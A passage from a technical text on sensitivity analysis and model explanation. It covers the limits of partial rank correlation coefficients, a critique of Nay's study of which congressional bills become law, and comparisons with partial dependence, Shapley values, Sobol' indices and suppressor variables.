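Ranking can also change which effects appear to be additive. Let X and Z be independent lognormal variables whose logarithms are standard normal, and let the output be their product. An extra unit of X adds Z to the output, so the two interact strongly, and a linear regression on the raw values explains only 54% of the variance. But the logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms, and taking logarithms doesn't change ranks, so a regression on ranks explains 95% of the variance in the ranked output. Saltelli and Sobolʹ (1995), in *About the use of rank transformation in sensitivity analysis of model output*, also value ranks for their robustness to long-tailed distributions. However, the result describes only the order of the outputs. If the output is a loss in dollars, an analyst who sees the 95% might not realize that the dollar effect of X depends on Z.

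### R² on ranks

The 95% is the R² on ranks. To calculate it, the analyst regresses the ranked output on all the ranked predictors and divides the variance of the fitted values by the variance of the ranked output. It measures how much of the variation in the output's ranks a linear function of the predictors' ranks can reproduce. It belongs beside any table of PRCCs, because the coefficients describe only the part of the model that this linear function reproduces.

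For Helton and Davis's function x₁ + x₂⁴, the benefit of using ranks depends heavily on the range of the inputs. When both inputs lie between 0 and 5, x₂ dominates the output and its effect is sharply curved. A regression on x₂ alone has an R² of 0.75 with raw values and 0.98 with ranks. When the inputs lie between 0 and 1, a regression on both has an R² of about 0.88 with either raw values or ranks.

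In Iooss and Lemaître's flood model, a linear regression on ranks fits the overflow above the dyke well (R² = 0.95) but fits the total cost of flooding, maintenance and construction less well (R² = 0.73). A higher dyke prevents costly floods but costs more to build, so the total cost does not simply rise or fall with dyke height. The squared SRRC of dyke height for this cost is 0.06, although a Morris screening had found the height to be one of the strongest influences on it.

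A high R² on ranks makes the signs more trustworthy and the sizes less informative. The formula for PRCC shows why. Suppose a predictor adds one percentage point to the explained variance:

| R² on ranks of the full regression | PRCC of the predictor |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 |

The sizes of PRCCs from two models are therefore comparable only if the models have a similar R² on ranks. A predictor that matters equally in both would look much stronger in the model that is closer to a sum of monotonic effects.

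R² also rises with the number of predictors. With 50 rows and 20 predictors unrelated to the output, it averages 0.41 by chance. Iooss and Lemaître recommend checking the fit on rows that the regression has not used. Even when R² is high and not inflated by chance, the coefficient can miss a predictor's U-shaped effect if that effect is in the few percent of variance that the regression leaves unexplained.

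### Effects that rise and then fall

Marino and colleagues use their predator–prey model to show that PRCC can miss an important input. On day 9, the predators' death rate had a PRCC of −0.73 with the number of prey but only −0.06 with the number of predators, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.07). The rate at which predators eat prey looked more important to the number of predators, with a significant PRCC of −0.17. But eFAST, a method that varies each input at its own frequency and measures how much of the output's variance follows that frequency, ranked the death rate first. A scatter plot shows that the number of predators rises over part of the death rate's range and falls over another part, and a straight line through the ranks averages the two. Marino and colleagues recommend calculating both PRCC and eFAST where possible.

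The sign of the coefficient can also depend on when the output is recorded. In one model of tuberculosis, the rate at which bacteria infect certain immune cells has a strongly negative PRCC with the number of bacteria outside cells just after infection, because the cells are taking bacteria in. Later the PRCC becomes strongly positive, because the infected cells burst and release more bacteria. Both signs are correct at the time they are measured, but a single coefficient for the whole infection would hide the change.

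Qian and Mahdi found that the plain correlation drops when a squared input's range extends to both sides of the turning point, and the partial correlation drops too. If (X₁ − 0.5)² replaces X₁², both correlations are almost zero for X₁, because the new term falls over the first half of the range and rises equally over the second.

The partial correlation falls to zero because of the turning point. The change also reduces the term's variance from 4/45 to 1/180, or from about 40% of the output's variance to 4%, but this does not explain the result. A straight-line term with the same small variance would have a partial correlation of 0.67 in this model.

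Kendall's coefficient would have missed this effect too. *An ordering for the strength of functional dependence* (2025) notes that Kendall's coefficient is also zero between a standard normal variable and its square.

### Opposite effects that cancel

A coefficient can also be zero when the output is linear in each predictor with the others held fixed. Let X and Z be independent standard normal variables and let the output be X·Z. Raising X by one unit changes the output by Z, which is positive in half the rows and negative in the other half. The PRCCs of X and Z are both zero.

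Four rows are enough to check this. If X and Z each take the values 1 and −1 in all combinations, the outputs are:

| X | Z | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

The average output is zero whether X is 1 or −1. A regression on X and Z has an R² of zero, even though the two predictors together determine the output.

With normal variables, the PRCC of X is +0.92 among the rows where Z is positive and −0.92 among the rows where Z is negative. These effects cancel across all rows because Z has a mean of 0. If the mean were 3, Z would be positive in 99.9% of rows and X would have a large positive PRCC. The coefficient depends on the mix of rows, as it does for the model that treats rich and poor city applicants differently.

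This example also shows a limitation of a common check, which is to plot the output against each parameter individually to see whether the relation is monotonic. *Stoichiometric ontogenetic development influences population dynamics* did this before calculating PRCCs. If the other inputs are held at one setting, such a plot cannot show whether the direction is the same at other settings. With Z held at 1, X·Z rises in a straight line with X, yet the PRCC is zero.

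Helton and Davis tested a function with both kinds of difficulty:

f = sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁

where all inputs lie between −π and π. Rank correlations detected x₁ but missed x₂ and x₃, even with 1,000 rows. Dividing x₂ into intervals and comparing the average output in each was enough to detect its effect with 100 rows. That method could not find x₃, which strengthens or weakens the effect of x₁ and so changes the spread of the output but not its average. Only a test that divided both the input and the output into intervals detected x₃, and it needed 1,000 rows.

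### Partial remedies

If an effect has one turning point, the analyst can split the range there and calculate a separate coefficient for each side. In Qian and Mahdi's altered function, the partial correlation of X₁, calculated on raw values, is −0.65 where X₁ is below 0.5 and +0.65 where it is above.

The study of algae and grazers split the ranges of several of its 14 parameters at their turning points. For example, it divided the maximum feeding rate of young grazers at 0.3 per day, drew new samples and recalculated the PRCCs. The results resembled those for the full ranges. Either the turning points had little influence on the coefficients, or they existed only near the baseline settings used for the plots. In both cases, the original signs look more reliable than before. Splitting becomes impractical when many predictors have turning points, because two ranges for each of ten predictors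 make 1,024 combinations. For an interaction such as X·Z, the analyst must split on Z to find the effect of X, which requires suspecting beforehand that the effect depends on Z.

The analyst can add an interaction term, a column containing the product of two predictors, as the law-making study in the next section does. If the output is X·Z, this column has the same ranks as the output, so R² on ranks rises from 0 to 1.

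The product is another predictor that cannot vary alone, so the coefficient of X itself becomes hard to interpret. Its sign may even depend on how the analyst centres the product. In raw values,

X·Z = X·(Z − 1) + X = X·(Z + 1) − X.

The coefficient of X is +1 when the extra column is X·(Z − 1) and −1 when it is X·(Z + 1). Each coefficient is the effect of X at the value of Z where the extra column is zero. An analyst who uses interaction terms should therefore report the effect of X at several stated values of Z.

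In *RKappa*, Sorokin, Sorokina and Armstrong (2018) present software for simulating how molecules combine, and warn that PRCC quickly moves towards zero when a relation is not monotonic. They suggest transforming the inputs and the output before calculating PRCCs, using ACE, an algorithm that searches for the transformations that make their relation as linear as possible. In their example, with seven parameters and 50 simulated settings, the p-value of one binding rate fell from 0.88 to 0.02.

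After the transformation, however, the sign of a coefficient no longer shows the direction of the effect. The rate at which bonds break had a PRCC of −0.47 before the transformation and +0.66 afterwards, and all seven coefficients became positive. ACE can turn a falling relation into a rising one by reversing the scale of the input, so the analyst has to read the direction from a plot of the transformation. The p-values are also too small, because ACE fitted the transformations to the same 50 rows that the test used.

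**Using a coefficient without a sign.** If the aim is only to find out whether a predictor matters, the analyst can drop the assumption of monotonicity. Chatterjee's rank coefficient sorts the rows by the predictor and measures how much the rank of the output, r, changes from each row to the next. For n rows without ties, a simple version is

ξ = 1 − 3 Σ |r_{i+1} − r_i| / (n² − 1).

If the predictor determines the output through a smooth curve, neighbouring rows have similar outputs and ξ is close to 1, even for a U shape. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) bases a family of sensitivity measures on this coefficient. For the model X₁ + 0.1X₂, the population value of ξ is 0.90 for X₁ and 0.005 for X₂, which reflects their importance far better than PRCCs of 0.999 and 0.91. But ξ would have the same values if X₂ lowered the output instead of raising it.

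## A worked study of a model that predicts which bills become law

Members of the US Congress introduce thousands of bills in each two-year term, and very few become law. In *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model*, Nay (2017) trained an ensemble, a model that combines several others, to estimate each bill's chance of becoming law. Nay then used PRCC to find which predictors raise or lower the estimate, an early application of the method to a machine-learning ensemble. Nay wanted to know the direction of each predictor's influence as well as its size, and pointed out that measures of influence for nonlinear models almost always give only the size.

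### The model and its forecasts

Nay tested the model on 68,863 bills introduced in the House and the Senate between 2001 and 2015, of which 2,513 became law. For each of the seven Congresses in this period, Nay trained the model only on earlier Congresses.

The first stage scores the text. Nay used word2vec, a neural-network method that represents words as lists of numbers, to train one language model on bills that had become law and another on bills that had failed. The program measures how well each language model predicts each sentence of a new bill. For each sentence, it then uses Bayes' rule to combine the two results with the share of past bills from the same chamber that became law, which gives a probability that the bill will become law. The average over all sentences is the bill's text score. The title gets a separate score in the same way.

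In the second stage, three models use these two scores along with facts about the bill and its sponsor. These facts include the chamber, the sponsor's committee posts, the share of the chamber that belongs to the sponsor's party, the number of cosponsors (other members who sign on to the bill), the subject, and the bill's length in characters. The models are a random forest, a penalized logistic regression, and a gradient boosted machine, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A final logistic regression combines their predictions, a technique known as stacking.

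Nay ran the experiment twice, once with the oldest version of each bill and once with the newest. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen bill that became law has a higher score than a randomly chosen bill that failed. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Information used | AUC, oldest versions | AUC, newest versions |
|---|---|---|
| Text and context | 0.85 | 0.96 |
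| Full text only | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Context only | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Title only | 0.80 | 0.81 |

A forecast that used only the past success rate of the bill's chamber had an AUC of 0.58.

The 0.85 is a better guide than the 0.96 to how well the model forecasts a new bill, because a bill's newest version shows how far it has already advanced. For 87% of the test bills, the newest version was still the one introduced, and Nay explains that these texts stay the same because the bills don't advance. If the other 13% included every bill that became law, then only about 10% of the failed bills had a later version, and checking whether the text had changed would by itself give an AUC of 0.95.

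The Affordable Care Act, for example, began as a short bill about housing taxes for service members. The model gave that version a 0.23 probability of becoming law and the final 906-page version 0.60.

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, also found that information about a bill's progress improves predictions. They asked language models to predict the fate of 99 bills on artificial intelligence, and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on adopted bills and the accuracy on failed bills. The models scored 0.80 from the bill's text alone, while a rule based only on whether the bill was a US federal one scored 0.86. Adding dated events that preceded the decision raised the models' score to 0.89, and the whole gain came from the 36% of bills with any recorded events. Le and colleagues do not regard this as a fully controlled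 test of forecasting, because their records of the models and of how they selected the bills are incomplete.

### Nay's coefficients

For the sensitivity analysis, Nay ran the model built to predict the 113th Congress (2013–2015) on observed data for bills from the 104th to the 112th. Nay did not vary one predictor while holding the others fixed, because Nay saw no sensible default values for the others.

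Nay turned each category into a yes/no indicator and added columns that multiply the chamber by bill characteristics, so the analysis could detect effects that differ between the House and the Senate. The PRCCs come from the 55,695 bills with no missing values, and their 95% intervals come from 1,000 bootstrap samples.

House bills became law at a rate of 0.043 and Senate bills at a rate of 0.025, but the PRCC of the House indicator is negative. Nay concludes that a reader who saw only the two rates could wrongly infer that introducing a bill in the House improves its odds, all else equal.

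Bill length has a negative coefficient in the model trained on the oldest versions of bills and a positive one in the model trained on the newest. When Nay repeated the analysis on models without text scores, the coefficient fell in both cases, but much more for the newest versions.

Less surprisingly, bills do better when the sponsor's party holds more of the chamber and when the sponsor has served more terms. More cosponsors also help, and the effect is stronger in the Senate for the newest versions and in the House for the oldest. The text score is by far the most important predictor for the newest versions, but for the oldest it is about as important as the party's share of the chamber.

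Among subjects, taxation and foreign trade have the most negative coefficients. Every subject's coefficient is relative to the reference category, Social Sciences and History, and would change with a different reference. This category is an unusual reference. In *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress*, Pereira, Preti and colleagues (2026) list it among the largely symbolic areas whose bills attract the most sponsors.

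The tax result also depends on what counts as success. Nay notes that some bills fail because Congress puts their content into other bills, and that this is especially common for taxes. A model trained on whether the bill itself became law treats the original bills as failures. The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024) reports that 7% of the Senate bills that reached the floor in the 115th Congress (2017–2019) had their language adopted in other measures, such as budget packages.

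Nay says that the estimates are not causal and may be biased for correlated predictors, but calls them the best available estimates of the relationships within the most accurate model.

### Two House figures that are not comparable

The criticisms below come from the published description of the method, not from a new run of the model. They show that the difference between the House coefficient and the enactment rates has several possible explanations, but not that the coefficient has the wrong sign.

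The coefficient differs from the two enactment rates in two ways, either of which could change the sign. It describes the model's predicted probabilities rather than what happened to bills, and it is adjusted for every other predictor, while the rates are unadjusted. To isolate the effect of the adjustment, an analyst needs the bivariate rank correlation between the House indicator and the same predicted probabilities. The reversal condition given earlier applies to that correlation, not to the enactment rates.

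Ranking alone could produce the difference. Suppose the model scores 1,000 bills from each chamber as follows:

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Bills with a probability of 0.70 | 43 | 25 |
| Probability for all other bills | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Average probability | 0.038 | 0.027 |

House bills have the higher average prediction, but nearly every Senate bill ranks above nearly every House bill. The bivariate rank correlation between House and the output is −0.90. These numbers are invented, but they resemble Nay's, where the median prediction was 0.71 for bills that became law and 0.01 for those that failed. Because so few bills succeed, a rank correlation mostly reflects how the model orders bills it gives almost no chance of becoming law.

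The success rates and the PRCC may also cover different bills. Nay does not say which Congresses the rates of 0.043 and 0.025 cover. They match the overall rate for 2001–2015 if 64% of the bills came from the House, so they probably describe the test bills. The PRCC rows run from 1995 to 2013. Nay's baseline forecasts for the 111th Congress are each chamber's past success rate, 0.05 for the House and 0.04 for the Senate. The gap between the chambers may therefore have been smaller in the PRCC rows.

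### What the adjustment holds fixed

The columns that multiply chamber by bill characteristics change the meaning of the House coefficient, much as the extra column did in the X·Z example. Suppose that 64% of bills come from the House and that bills in the two chambers have the same range of lengths. Suppose also that a House origin raises a bill's output by 2 percentile points for the shortest bills, by 12 points for the longest, and by steadily increasing amounts in between. An analyst regresses the ranked output on chamber, length and one product column:

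| Product column | Coefficient of House, in percentile points |
|---|---|
| House × length | −0.8 |
| Senate × length | −6.9 |

A House origin helps every bill, yet both coefficients and the PRCCs are negative. In the first version, all Senate bills have a product of zero and share the lowest ranks, while every House bill ranks above them. The House coefficient describes the gap between the chambers when the product column has the same rank in both, which would require a bill shorter than any in the data. The problem is worse in the second version. Nay's article gives the product of a Senate indicator and the number of characters as an example, and does not mention centring the columns. Without the exact columns, a reader cannot tell which bills the House coefficient describes.

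The text scores create another difficulty because they already depend on the chamber. Each score starts from the chamber's past success rate, so the same sentence gets a higher probability in a House bill than in a Senate bill. Adjusting for the scores therefore removes part of any advantage House bills have.

The ensemble has two such scores, one for the body and one for the title, and may have to correct for counting the chamber's rate twice. Suppose the wording of a bill's body multiplies its odds of becoming law by 5 and the wording of its title multiplies them by 4. With success rates of 0.043 and 0.025, the starting odds are 0.045 for a House bill and 0.026 for a Senate bill. Multiplying these by 20 gives the correct final odds, which correspond to probabilities of 0.47 and 0.34. But each text score already includes the starting odds, so a model that multiplies the odds from the two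 scores has to divide by the starting odds once. It divides by a larger number for House bills, so for given text scores its House input lowers the output, even though House bills do better than Senate bills with the same wording. Nay's ensemble is more complicated, since it averages over sentences and combines trees with regressions, but it has the same duplicated information.

Adjusting for the number of cosponsors also affects the comparison. Twenty cosponsors are a fifth of the Senate but less than 5% of the House. Pereira and colleagues, who studied bills from 1973 to 2025, set the threshold for a large coalition at 20 members in the House and eight in the Senate. They found that in both chambers, bills with more sponsors were more likely to pass the chamber where they began, though they don't present this as an effect of the coalition. If support matters as a share of the chamber, a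 House bill with the same number of cosponsors as a Senate bill has weaker support, and a model could reasonably give it a lower probability. The negative sign would then describe the model correctly, but it would not mean that a House bill does worse than a Senate bill with comparable support.

### Bill length and signs of progress

The opposite signs for length come from two models trained separately on different data, so they are not an example of marginal and partial effects differing in sign. In the newest versions of bills, length can reflect a bill's progress. The 21st Century Cures Act, for instance, began as a tsunami-warning bill of about 30 pages and had 312 pages shortly before it became law. A model trained on the newest versions may therefore learn that very long bills tend to be ones Congress has used to pass a large package of measures.

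Nay gives a similar explanation for another predictor, whether a version of a bill dates from the second year of a Congress. For the newest version, a second-year date can be a sign that someone is still updating the bill. For the oldest version, it usually means only that the sponsor introduced the bill that year, which Nay says is little guide to whether it will succeed.

Progress may not fully explain the result for length. Nay found a lower coefficient for length in the model without text scores, even though that model has fewer other signs of progress and might be expected to rely more on length. This could happen if longer bills tend to have lower text scores. Suppose the standardized output is 0.8 × text score + 0.1 × length, and the two predictors have a correlation of −0.3. By Cochran's formula, a regression that leaves out the text score gives length a slope of 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.8 =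 −0.14. A model trained without the text score would learn roughly this negative slope.

Nay takes the difference as a sign that controlling for an accurate text score isolates the effects of the other predictors. That is plausible as a claim about bills, but the comparison doesn't test it cleanly, because leaving out the text scores changed both the model and the controls. Each coefficient may accurately describe its own model. To measure how much the adjustment itself matters, an analyst could keep the full model's output and drop only the text scores from the PRCC controls.

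The analyst could test the role of progress by retraining the newest-version model with each bill's original length instead of its latest length. If the coefficient of length turned negative, the positive sign would probably be due to bills growing after their introduction.

### Training rows and narrow intervals

Nay measured the model's accuracy on bills outside its training data, but calculated the coefficients from 55,695 rows of the data used to train the model for the 113th Congress. A random forest's prediction for a bill in its training data partly reflects that bill's actual outcome, because some of the trees were fitted to it. The coefficients may therefore reflect these known outcomes as well as the general pattern that the model would apply to a new bill. Repeating the analysis on bills from the 113th Congress would show how much the known outcomes affect the coefficients.

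The intervals do not account for error from incomplete adjustment. With so many rows, a coefficient near zero has a 95% interval of only about ±0.008. In the earlier Z + W example, incomplete adjustment produced a coefficient of 0.039, almost five times that margin, for a predictor the model did not use. Nay also does not report R² on ranks, which would measure how much of the ensemble's behaviour the coefficients describe.

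Even as a measure of sampling error, the intervals may be too narrow. The ordinary bootstrap treats bills as independent, but members of Congress often introduce similar ones. Nay counted 296 failed bills with "Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act" in the title, most of them attempts to amend or repeal the act. Pereira and colleagues found that one in ten House bills with 51 sponsors had exactly the same sponsors as at least one other bill. Resampling groups of related bills would give more realistic intervals.

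The coefficients also come from a particular period. About 4% of the bills in Nay's test became law. In the 118th Congress (2023–2025), members introduced nearly 19,000 bills, and 137 had become law with two weeks left, according to the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive*. A model trained on recent bills could predict lower probabilities, and its coefficients could have different signs.

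### Switching the chamber

Running the model would settle the sign of the House effect, which more elaborate adjustment would not do. The analyst takes each bill, records the output with the chamber set to House and again with it set to Senate, and averages the differences. This direct-change test needs no product columns because the trees apply whatever interactions they have learned. The analyst should report the average difference in probability alongside the average difference in rank, since the two could have opposite signs. The share of bills whose output rises would show whether a single sign describes the model.

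The analyst still has to decide which other inputs to change along with the chamber. Switching only the House indicator shows how the ensemble uses that input, while also recalculating the text scores with the other chamber's success rate shows how the whole system responds to a bill's origin. In the example with two text scores, the House bill has a probability of 0.47. Switching only the indicator to Senate raises it to 0.61, while switching the indicator and recalculating both scores lowers it to 0.34. A realistic switch would also have to replace the sponsor's party's share of the original chamber with its share of the other one.

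## What other global explanation methods say about the same predictor

Several widely used methods run a black box on altered rows, as in the example of switching a bill's chamber and running the model again. They differ in which rows they use and how they average the results. The earlier example with two predictors is simple enough to work out each method's result exactly. Its output is Z − 0.5X, where X and Z are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. X has a bivariate rank correlation of +0.43 with the output and a PRCC of −0.92.

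### Three curves for one predictor

The simplest curve shows the average output over the rows that share each observed value of X. In the earlier calculation, this average was 0.3 at X = 1, and the whole curve is 0.3x. The curve rises, which agrees with the positive bivariate correlation.

To calculate partial dependence, the analyst sets X to the same value in every row, leaves Z unchanged, runs the model and averages the outputs. Z still averages zero, so the average output at X = 1 is −0.5. Repeating this for other values of X gives the line −0.5x.

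To compute accumulated local effects, the analyst divides the range of X into narrow intervals and runs the model twice for each row, with X set to the lower and then the upper end of the row's interval, leaving Z unchanged. The analyst then averages the differences in output within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. Between X = 1.0 and X = 1.1, every row's output falls by 0.05, so the slope is again −0.5.

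| Curve for X | Output Z − 0.5X | Output X·Z |
|---|---|---|
| Average output at each observed X | 0.3x | 0.8x² |
| Partial dependence | −0.5x | 0 |
| Accumulated local effects | −0.5x | 0.4x² |

The last column shows that partial dependence and accumulated local effects can disagree when predictors interact. Partial dependence multiplies x by the average of all the Z values, which is zero, so its curve is flat. Accumulated local effects form a U shape because rows near X = 1 have an average Z of 0.8, so raising X raises their average output, while near X = −1 raising X lowers it. The average output at each value of X climbs twice as steeply as the accumulated local effects because Z also changes with X.

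Partial dependence also uses rows that rarely occur in the data. X exceeds Z by more than 2 in fewer than one row in a thousand, but when the analyst sets X to 2 in every row, it does in half of them. Suppose the model adds 5 to the output in that region, where it had almost no training data. Partial dependence then rises from 0.1 at X = 0 to 1.5 at X = 2, while accumulated local effects still fall by 0.92, close to the original fall of 1. Apley and Zhu proposed accumulated local effects in 2020 largely to avoid such rows.

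### Averages that hide opposite effects

Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, show how much partial dependence can hide even when the predictors are independent. One of their test functions is

y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + (10x₂ if x₃ > 0),

where each predictor lies between −1 and 1. Raising x₂ by one unit raises the output by 5 when x₃ is positive and lowers it by 5 otherwise. The two effects cancel, so the partial dependence curve for x₂ is flat, and its PRCC is zero for the same reason.

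An individual conditional expectation curve shows how the model's output for one row changes as one predictor varies and the row's other values stay fixed. Partial dependence is the average of these curves. Palar and colleagues measure a predictor's importance both by the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve and by the average standard deviation of the individual curves.

| Predictor | Importance from the average curve | Importance from individual curves |
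|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| x₂ | 0.003 | 2.908 |
| x₃ | 0.010 | 2.505 |

By the first measure, x₁ matters almost 40 times as much as x₂. By the second, x₂ matters 25 times as much as x₁.

The second measure still does not show the direction of an effect. Every curve for x₂ has the same spread, whether it rises or falls, so the importance does not vary between rows and does not reveal an interaction. Palar and colleagues therefore also correlate each individual curve with the average curve. In a model of the load on a wind turbine's tower, these correlations hardly varied for wind speed (a standard deviation of 0.06) but varied more for wind direction (0.28), so the average curve is a better guide to the effect of wind speed. This check fails when the average curve is flat, as it is for x₂, and the analyst then has to look at the curves or count how many rise. For Z − 0.5X, every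 individual curve is a line with slope −0.5, so the average curve has that slope too.

### Two Shapley values for X

To calculate Shapley values for one row, the analyst adds the predictors one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages these changes over every possible order. The interventional and observational versions, which Chen and colleagues compared on loan data, differ in how they calculate the expected output when only some predictors are known.

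| Known predictors | Interventional expectation | Observational expectation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X | −0.5X | 0.8X − 0.5X = 0.3X |
| Z | Z | Z − 0.5 × 0.8Z = 0.6Z |
| X and Z | Z − 0.5X | Z − 0.5X |

In the interventional version, knowing X does not change the expected value of Z. Adding X first contributes −0.5X, and adding it after Z contributes (Z − 0.5X) − Z = −0.5X, so the Shapley value of X is −0.5X.

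In the observational version, X also serves as a clue to Z. Adding X first contributes 0.3X, and adding it after Z contributes (Z − 0.5X) − 0.6Z = 0.4Z − 0.5X. The average is

½(0.3X) + ½(0.4Z − 0.5X) = 0.2Z − 0.1X.

For a row with X = 1 and Z = 0.8, the output is 0.3. The interventional version gives −0.5 to X and +0.8 to Z, while the observational version gives +0.06 to X and +0.24 to Z. Both pairs add up to 0.3, but the value for X is negative in the first and positive in the second.

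The expression 0.2Z − 0.1X is exactly a fifth of the output, so X gets positive credit in every row with a positive output, whatever the value of X. This match occurs only because the correlation happens to be 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, the observational value would be 0.125Z − 0.25X.

Analysts often turn Shapley values into a global explanation by plotting them against the predictor. The interventional values lie on a line with slope −0.5. The observational values are scattered. On average they rise by 0.06 per unit of X, but at any fixed Z they fall by 0.1 per unit, so their plot has the same sign reversal that the explanation was supposed to resolve.

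### What unsigned measures add

Unsigned measures can detect the U-shaped effects that PRCC misses. One test function used by Palar and colleagues includes the terms 20(x₃ − 0.5)² and −5x₅, where the predictors are independent and lie between 0 and 1. The Sobol' indices of x₃ and x₅ are both about 0.09, although the PRCC of x₃ is zero.

Permutation importance measures how much shuffling a column increases the prediction error, so it needs recorded outcomes as well as model outputs. Suppose the outcome is Z − 0.5X plus independent noise. Shuffling X then adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to the mean squared error, and shuffling Z adds 2. The increase for X exceeds the output's total variance of 0.45 because Z and 0.5X tend to rise together in the original rows and partly cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and shuffling removes this cancellation. If the analyst instead dropped X and retrained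 the model, the error would grow by only 0.09, because the new coefficient on Z would partly account for the effect of X.

Each predictor has two main Sobol' indices. The first-order index of X is the variance of the average output at each value of X, divided by the total variance, or 0.09/0.45 = 0.20 here. The total index is the share of variance that remains when every predictor except X is known. The Shapley effect of X is the explained variance that X adds when predictors are added one at a time, averaged over every order of adding them. Lindeman's method does the same for linear regression.

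With independent predictors, the Shapley effect lies between the first-order and total indices, and the gap between those indices reflects interactions. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, derive formulas for two correlated normal predictors in a linear model. Applied to Z − 0.5X, their formulas give these values for X:

| Correlation of X and Z | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
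|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

Every line uses the same function. At correlations of 0 and 0.8, X has identical values on all three measures, although its marginal effect is negative in the first case and positive in the second. At 0.5, an analyst who calculated only first-order indices would think X irrelevant. At 0.95, the first-order indices of X and Z add up to 1.59, so they no longer divide the output variance into shares.

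Shapley effects add up to 1, but they can be positive for a predictor that the model doesn't use. If the output equals Z and X has a correlation of 0.8 with Z, the Shapley effect of X is 0.32. Iooss and Prieur show that the Sobol' indices are more informative here. X has a first-order index of 0.64 and a total index of zero, which together indicate that X matters only through its correlation with Z.

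*Importance measures with dependent inputs* (Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon, 2025) presents an alternative, called proportional marginal effects, that gives unused predictors a share of zero. "Marginal" here has the economists' sense of an additional contribution. With two predictors, the method divides the variance in proportion to their total indices. For Z − 0.5X, it gives X 20% at every correlation in the table. However, two nearly identical predictors can receive very different shares, whereas Shapley effects give them similar ones. If one of the two is unused, no method can give it a share of zero and also give both similar shares.

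The choice affected how many inputs could be dropped in their study of an optical filter with 13 layers. The inputs were manufacturing errors in the layers, with correlations of about 0.95. Shapley effects ranged only from 5.8% to 10.9%, so a rule to drop inputs below 5% would have removed none. The proportional shares ranged from 2.1% to 23.4%, and the same rule removed seven. A fast substitute for the filter model predicted 98.8% of the variance using the remaining six inputs, compared with 99.5% using all 13. *Variance-based importance measures for machine learning model interpretability* similarly concludes that the right measure depends on whether the predictors are correlated and whether the user wants to detect influential ones or rank them.

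### How far the rankings agree in practice

Methods that disagree on carefully chosen functions may still give similar rankings for real models. In *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) applied seven methods, including the Morris method, Sobol' indices, linear regression and random forests, to three environmental simulators. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

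| Simulated output | Inputs varied | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|
| River flow | 6 | 0.80 |
| Dissolved phosphorus in a river | 13 | 0.89 |
| Biomass of harvested barley | 12 | 0.83 |

The methods mostly identified the same dominant inputs, even where one of them fitted badly. Linear regression explained only about 30% of the variance in river flow, but its two leading inputs were the same as those from the other methods. The weights were less consistent. For phosphorus, regression gave equal weight to the two leading inputs, how slowly groundwater drains and how much phosphorus it contains, while the total Sobol' index gave the first almost four times the weight of the second.

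Newman and colleagues did not test PRCC, but they ranked the inputs in the linear regression by the absolute value of the t-statistic, which always gives the same order as the absolute partial correlation of the raw values. Their results therefore offer mild support for ranking inputs by PRCC in a designed sample. They provide no evidence about signs, because all the measures were unsigned, or about correlated predictors, because the methods sampled the inputs as if they were independent.

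### The dispute over suppressor variables

A suppressor variable improves a model's predictions even though it has no association with the target, the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose the target is either −1 or +1, one predictor is the target plus some noise, and a second predictor is only that noise. The second predictor is useless by itself, but subtracting it from the first gives the target exactly.

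In the running example, X becomes a suppressor when its correlation with Z is 0.5 and the target is the output plus independent noise. Z is then 0.5X plus a part unrelated to X, so the formula Z − 0.5X leaves only the unrelated part. The bivariate rank correlation of X with the output is zero, but its PRCC is −0.91.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the results of many explanation methods for a similar two-predictor classifier. Partial dependence, permutation importance and both versions of Shapley values give the suppressor a non-zero score. The average output at each observed value of the suppressor and its covariance with the output are both zero. The paper also shows that a suppressor's weight in the model can be more than twice that of the informative predictor.

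Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) that such scores mislead readers, who take "important" to mean that a predictor carries information about the target. They propose that a method should mark a predictor as important only if that predictor is associated with the target. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to judge whether a patient's reading is unusually high for their age. A doctor who sees age marked as important may conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease, or may distrust a model that is working correctly.

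They also question what it means for a model to use a suppressor. Suppose X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the target and the suppressor X₂ is unrelated to Y. The model X₁ + X₂ recovers Y. If a real change raises X₂ by one unit, X₁ falls by one unit and the output stays the same. Raising X₂ increases the output only if someone edits the recorded value of X₂ and leaves X₁ unchanged.

The reply is that the model does use the suppressor, so an explanation of the model should report it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) supports the critics' view but clearly states both meanings of importance, which are influence on the model's decisions and association with the target. A suppressor influences the decisions without being associated with the target. A developer who deleted it for lacking that association would make the model's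 predictions worse.

The influence also matters if the population changes, because the output is uncorrelated with X only while the correlation between X and Z is 0.5. An auditor who saw only the original zero correlation would not know that it could become positive or negative among other applicants. This is a good reason to report the partial effect, although it does not make X informative about the target.

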